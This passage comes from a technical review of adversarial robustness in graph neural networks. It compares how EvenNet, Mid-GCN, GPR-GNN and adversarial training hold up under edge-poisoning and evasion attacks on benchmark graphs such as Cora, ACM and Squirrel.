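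Averaging over two-step neighbours removes more noise than averaging over direct neighbours because there are more of them. If a node has $d$ direct neighbours and roughly $d^2$ two-step neighbours, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as $0.125\sqrt d$ for one step and $0.016\,d$ for two. Two-step paths are then more informative only if nodes have more than about 64 direct neighbours, and nodes in the Snap Patents sample have about five on average. The sample has $h=0.134$, so a two-step path would end in its starting class 20.5% of the time if the cross-class edges were evenly spread.

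Links between classes may not be evenly spread, and a regular pattern can make two-step paths more likely to return to the starting class. For example, if five classes form a ring and every edge joins two adjacent classes, half of all two-step paths return to the starting class, although the homophily $h$ is 0. EvenNet's argument therefore needs either two classes or a regular pattern of links between classes, and does not apply to heterophilous graphs in general.

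### Poisoning attacks on homophilous graphs

Lei and colleagues tested EvenNet against Metattack and MinMax with 20% of the edges changed. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora and on ACM, a network of research papers with three classes and $h=0.82$.

| Model | Cora, Metattack | Cora, MinMax | ACM, Metattack | ACM, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.60 | 59.81 | 85.74 | 85.66 |
| GCN | 63.76 | 69.21 | 68.29 | 69.37 |
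| GNNGuard | 75.98 | 73.23 | 62.19 | 66.15 |
| Pro-GNN | 75.25 | 77.91 | 83.99 | 73.51 |
| FAGCN | 72.14 | 64.90 | 85.93 | 81.49 |
| GPR-GNN | 76.27 | 77.18 | 88.79 | 88.24 |
| EvenNet | 77.74 | 78.40 | 89.78 | 89.80 |

On ACM, GNNGuard scores lower than an undefended GCN and more than 19 points below an MLP, even though the graph is homophilous. EvenNet beats the MLP by about four points on ACM and by almost 20 on Cora, so it still gets useful information from the attacked graph.

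Dropping the odd powers contributes little of this robustness. GPR-GNN keeps them and scores only 1.0 to 1.6 points lower than EvenNet in the four tests, about as much as results vary between data splits. Most of the robustness seems to come from what the two models share, an MLP followed by a learned filter. pGNN, another spectral model that keeps odd-length paths, scored 89.92% on ACM under Metattack, slightly higher than EvenNet.

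The attacks disturbed two-step paths less than single edges, though the difference was sometimes small. After Metattack on Cora, $h$ was 0.42 in the training part of the graph and 0.70 in the test part, a gap of 0.28, while the gap for two-step neighbours was 0.13. MinMax produced gaps of 0.38 for one step and 0.32 for two.

EvenNet's advantage is clearest when an attack changes homophily drastically. In an evasion test on ACM, where DICE made changes equal to 120% of the number of edges, EvenNet scored 88.7% and GPR-GNN 63.4%. When 60% of Cora's edges were changed at random, with no large homophily gap between training and test nodes, EvenNet scored 76.0% and GPR-GNN 76.7%. EvenNet therefore helps against the large homophily changes it was designed for, but attacks rarely cause them at the budgets researchers normally use.

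The paper also tests injection attacks with HAO, the objective that rewards similarity between injected nodes and their neighbours. On Citeseer, under PGD with HAO, EvenNet scored 71.7% and a faster version of GNNGuard scored 58.1%, both with layer normalisation. On ogbn-arxiv, the GNNGuard variant did better, scoring 69.4% against EvenNet's 59.0%. EvenNet does not compare features, so giving injected nodes similar features does not help them evade it.

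### Chameleon and Squirrel again

An appendix covers MinMax attacks on Chameleon and Squirrel with 20% of the edges changed.

| Model | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 48.84 | 30.31 |
| GCN | 49.93 | 31.16 |
| GNNGuard (faster version) | 45.34 | 27.34 |
| H2GCN | 51.42 | 28.41 |
| FAGCN | 49.98 | 33.64 |
| GPR-GNN | 50.42 | 32.47 |
| EvenNet | 52.87 | 33.21 |

Under attack, EvenNet ranks first on Chameleon and second on Squirrel, but it beats the MLP by only four and three points respectively. It scored 66.1% and 49.8% on the clean versions of these graphs, so the attack removed most of the benefit of the edges. Restricting the filter loses little accuracy on clean graphs. EvenNet was never more than about two points behind GPR-GNN on the eight in the paper.

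Balance theory cannot explain these results, because both graphs have five classes and an $h$ of about 0.22. If cross-class edges were spread evenly, a two-step path would end in its starting class almost exactly 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Duplicate nodes are a more likely explanation. Two articles with the same links are always two steps apart, so a filter that keeps two-step paths connects a test article directly to its duplicate in the training set. Running the same test on the versions without duplicates would show how much of the lead depends on them.

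### Mid-GCN and middle frequencies

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed a filter with a different rationale. Each eigenvalue $x$ of $P$ corresponds to a pattern of values over the nodes. Patterns with $x$ near 1 vary smoothly across edges (low frequency), and patterns with $x$ near −1 tend to change sign from one node to the next (high frequency). The researchers observed that Metattack changes the eigenvalues in the middle least on Cora and Citeseer, and designed Mid-GCN to keep those:

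$$Z=(\alpha I-P)(I+P)XW.$$

At $\alpha=1$, this is $(I-P^2)XW$, which contains only even powers. It multiplies middle frequencies by 1 and both extremes by 0. EvenNet could learn the same filter, although its paper describes EvenNet as suppressing middle frequencies and keeping the extremes. The two explanations for robustness are therefore almost opposite.

Mid-GCN did not use $\alpha=1$ on any of the six graphs in the study. The table shows the factors by which the filter multiplies each kind of pattern at the $\alpha$ values chosen for Cora and Actor.

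| $\alpha$ | Smooth ($x=1$) | Middle ($x=0$) | Alternating ($x=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (Cora) | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 (Actor) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On Cora, the filter amplifies the smoothest pattern twice as much as the middle ones, with the opposite sign, so its success there cannot be due to middle frequencies alone.

With 20% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, Mid-GCN reached 76.6% accuracy, against 73.3% for Pro-GNN and 61.8% for GPR-GNN. The GPR-GNN figure is 14.5 points below the 76.3% that Lei and colleagues reported in the EvenNet paper for the same attack and budget. That gap is about ten times EvenNet's lead over GPR-GNN, so the ranking of these filters depends heavily on set-up. Lei and colleagues tuned GPR-GNN's starting weights, which may explain part of the gap.

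Huang and colleagues also tested Actor, under the name Film, with 25% of the edges changed. Mid-GCN's accuracy fell from 34.3% to 33.2%, while a GCN's fell from 27.8% to 25.4%. At $\alpha=2$ the filter expands to $2I+P-P^2$, which gives a node's own features the largest weight. An MLP beats a GCN on Actor anyway, so Mid-GCN may be robust there because it relies less on the graph, but the study has no MLP baseline to test this.

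*Convex--Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents DCQ-GNN, which uses quadratic filters. When DICE changed 20% of Pubmed's edges, DCQ-GNN lost 4.5% of its clean accuracy, compared with 7.9% for BernNet, an earlier learned filter, and 23.8% for a GCN. Pubmed is homophilous and DICE is a weak attack, so this result doesn't show how well DCQ-GNN would hold up on heterophilous graphs or against stronger attacks.

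### Adaptive attacks and adversarial training

The poisoning attacks in the EvenNet paper used a GCN as their surrogate, so they show little about an attacker who targets EvenNet's filter. Such an attack should be easy to build, as with GraphSAGE and H2GCN. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes Prob-PGD, a method that searches for the edge changes that most alter a given filter's output. It needs no labels and works for any filter, so an attacker could apply it to an even polynomial. However, a large change in a node's output vector does not always change its predicted class.

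Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, tested GPR-GNN against adaptive evasion attacks, with test nodes that were absent during training. On Cora, a budget of 25% of the edges lowered the accuracy of a normally trained GPR-GNN from 81.8% to 52.0%. They did not test EvenNet, but it has the same form as GPR-GNN, and the same attack could run on it unchanged.

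Their main subject was adversarial training, in which each round of training first attacks the current model and then fits it to the attacked graph:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\sum_i\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big).$$

$\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. A GCN has little room to adjust because its filter is fixed, whereas GPR-GNN can change the weight of each path length.

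Earlier studies included the test nodes in training. This allows a trivial solution in which the model memorises the right answers from the clean graph and ignores edges. A GPR-GNN trained in this way on Cora kept 81.7% accuracy even when as many edges were changed as the graph contained. Gosch and colleagues therefore removed the test nodes from training. They also introduced an attack, LR-BCD, that limits the edges changed at each node to half the node's number of neighbours. The table shows percentage accuracy under this attack with a total budget of 25%.

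| Graph | GCN | GPR-GNN | GPR-GNN, adversarial training | The same model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 57.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| Citeseer | 45.3 | 50.8 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| WikiCS | 35.4 | 49.7 | 62.8 | 73.3 |
| Synthetic, heterophilous | 45.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 85.5 |
| Squirrel without duplicates | 15.8 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 37.8 |

On Citeseer, GPR-GNN ended up more robust than any other model in the study, while a GCN with the same training reached only 56.2%. GPR-GNN gained 19 points. GAT, which learns a weight for each neighbour, gained more, rising 24 points from a much lower start, while ChebNetII, another learned filter, rose by only six. Part of GPR-GNN's gain came from self-training rather than from training on attacked graphs. Self-training, which is included in the procedure, uses a first model's predictions as extra labels, and it alone raised GPR-GNN to 63.7%.

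The limit on changes per node also affects what the filter learns. Without it, an attack can replace whole neighbourhoods, since a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes and the average node has fewer than six neighbours. After training against such attacks on a small social network, GPR-GNN made almost no use of the edges. On Citeseer, its filter switched from low-pass to high-pass, with weights like those Chien and colleagues found when edges carried little information. With the limit, the filter stayed low-pass and continued to use the graph.

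The gains on heterophilous graphs are less impressive when compared with a classifier that uses only each node's own features. The synthetic graph has an $h$ of about 0.19 and two classes, whose feature centres lie 1.5 standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier without edges would therefore be right about 77% of the time. GPR-GNN with adversarial training beats that figure on the clean graph but falls ten points below it under attack. On Squirrel without duplicates, its accuracy under attack is 33.8%, slightly below the 34% to 38% that networks using only own features reached in the earlier comparisons.
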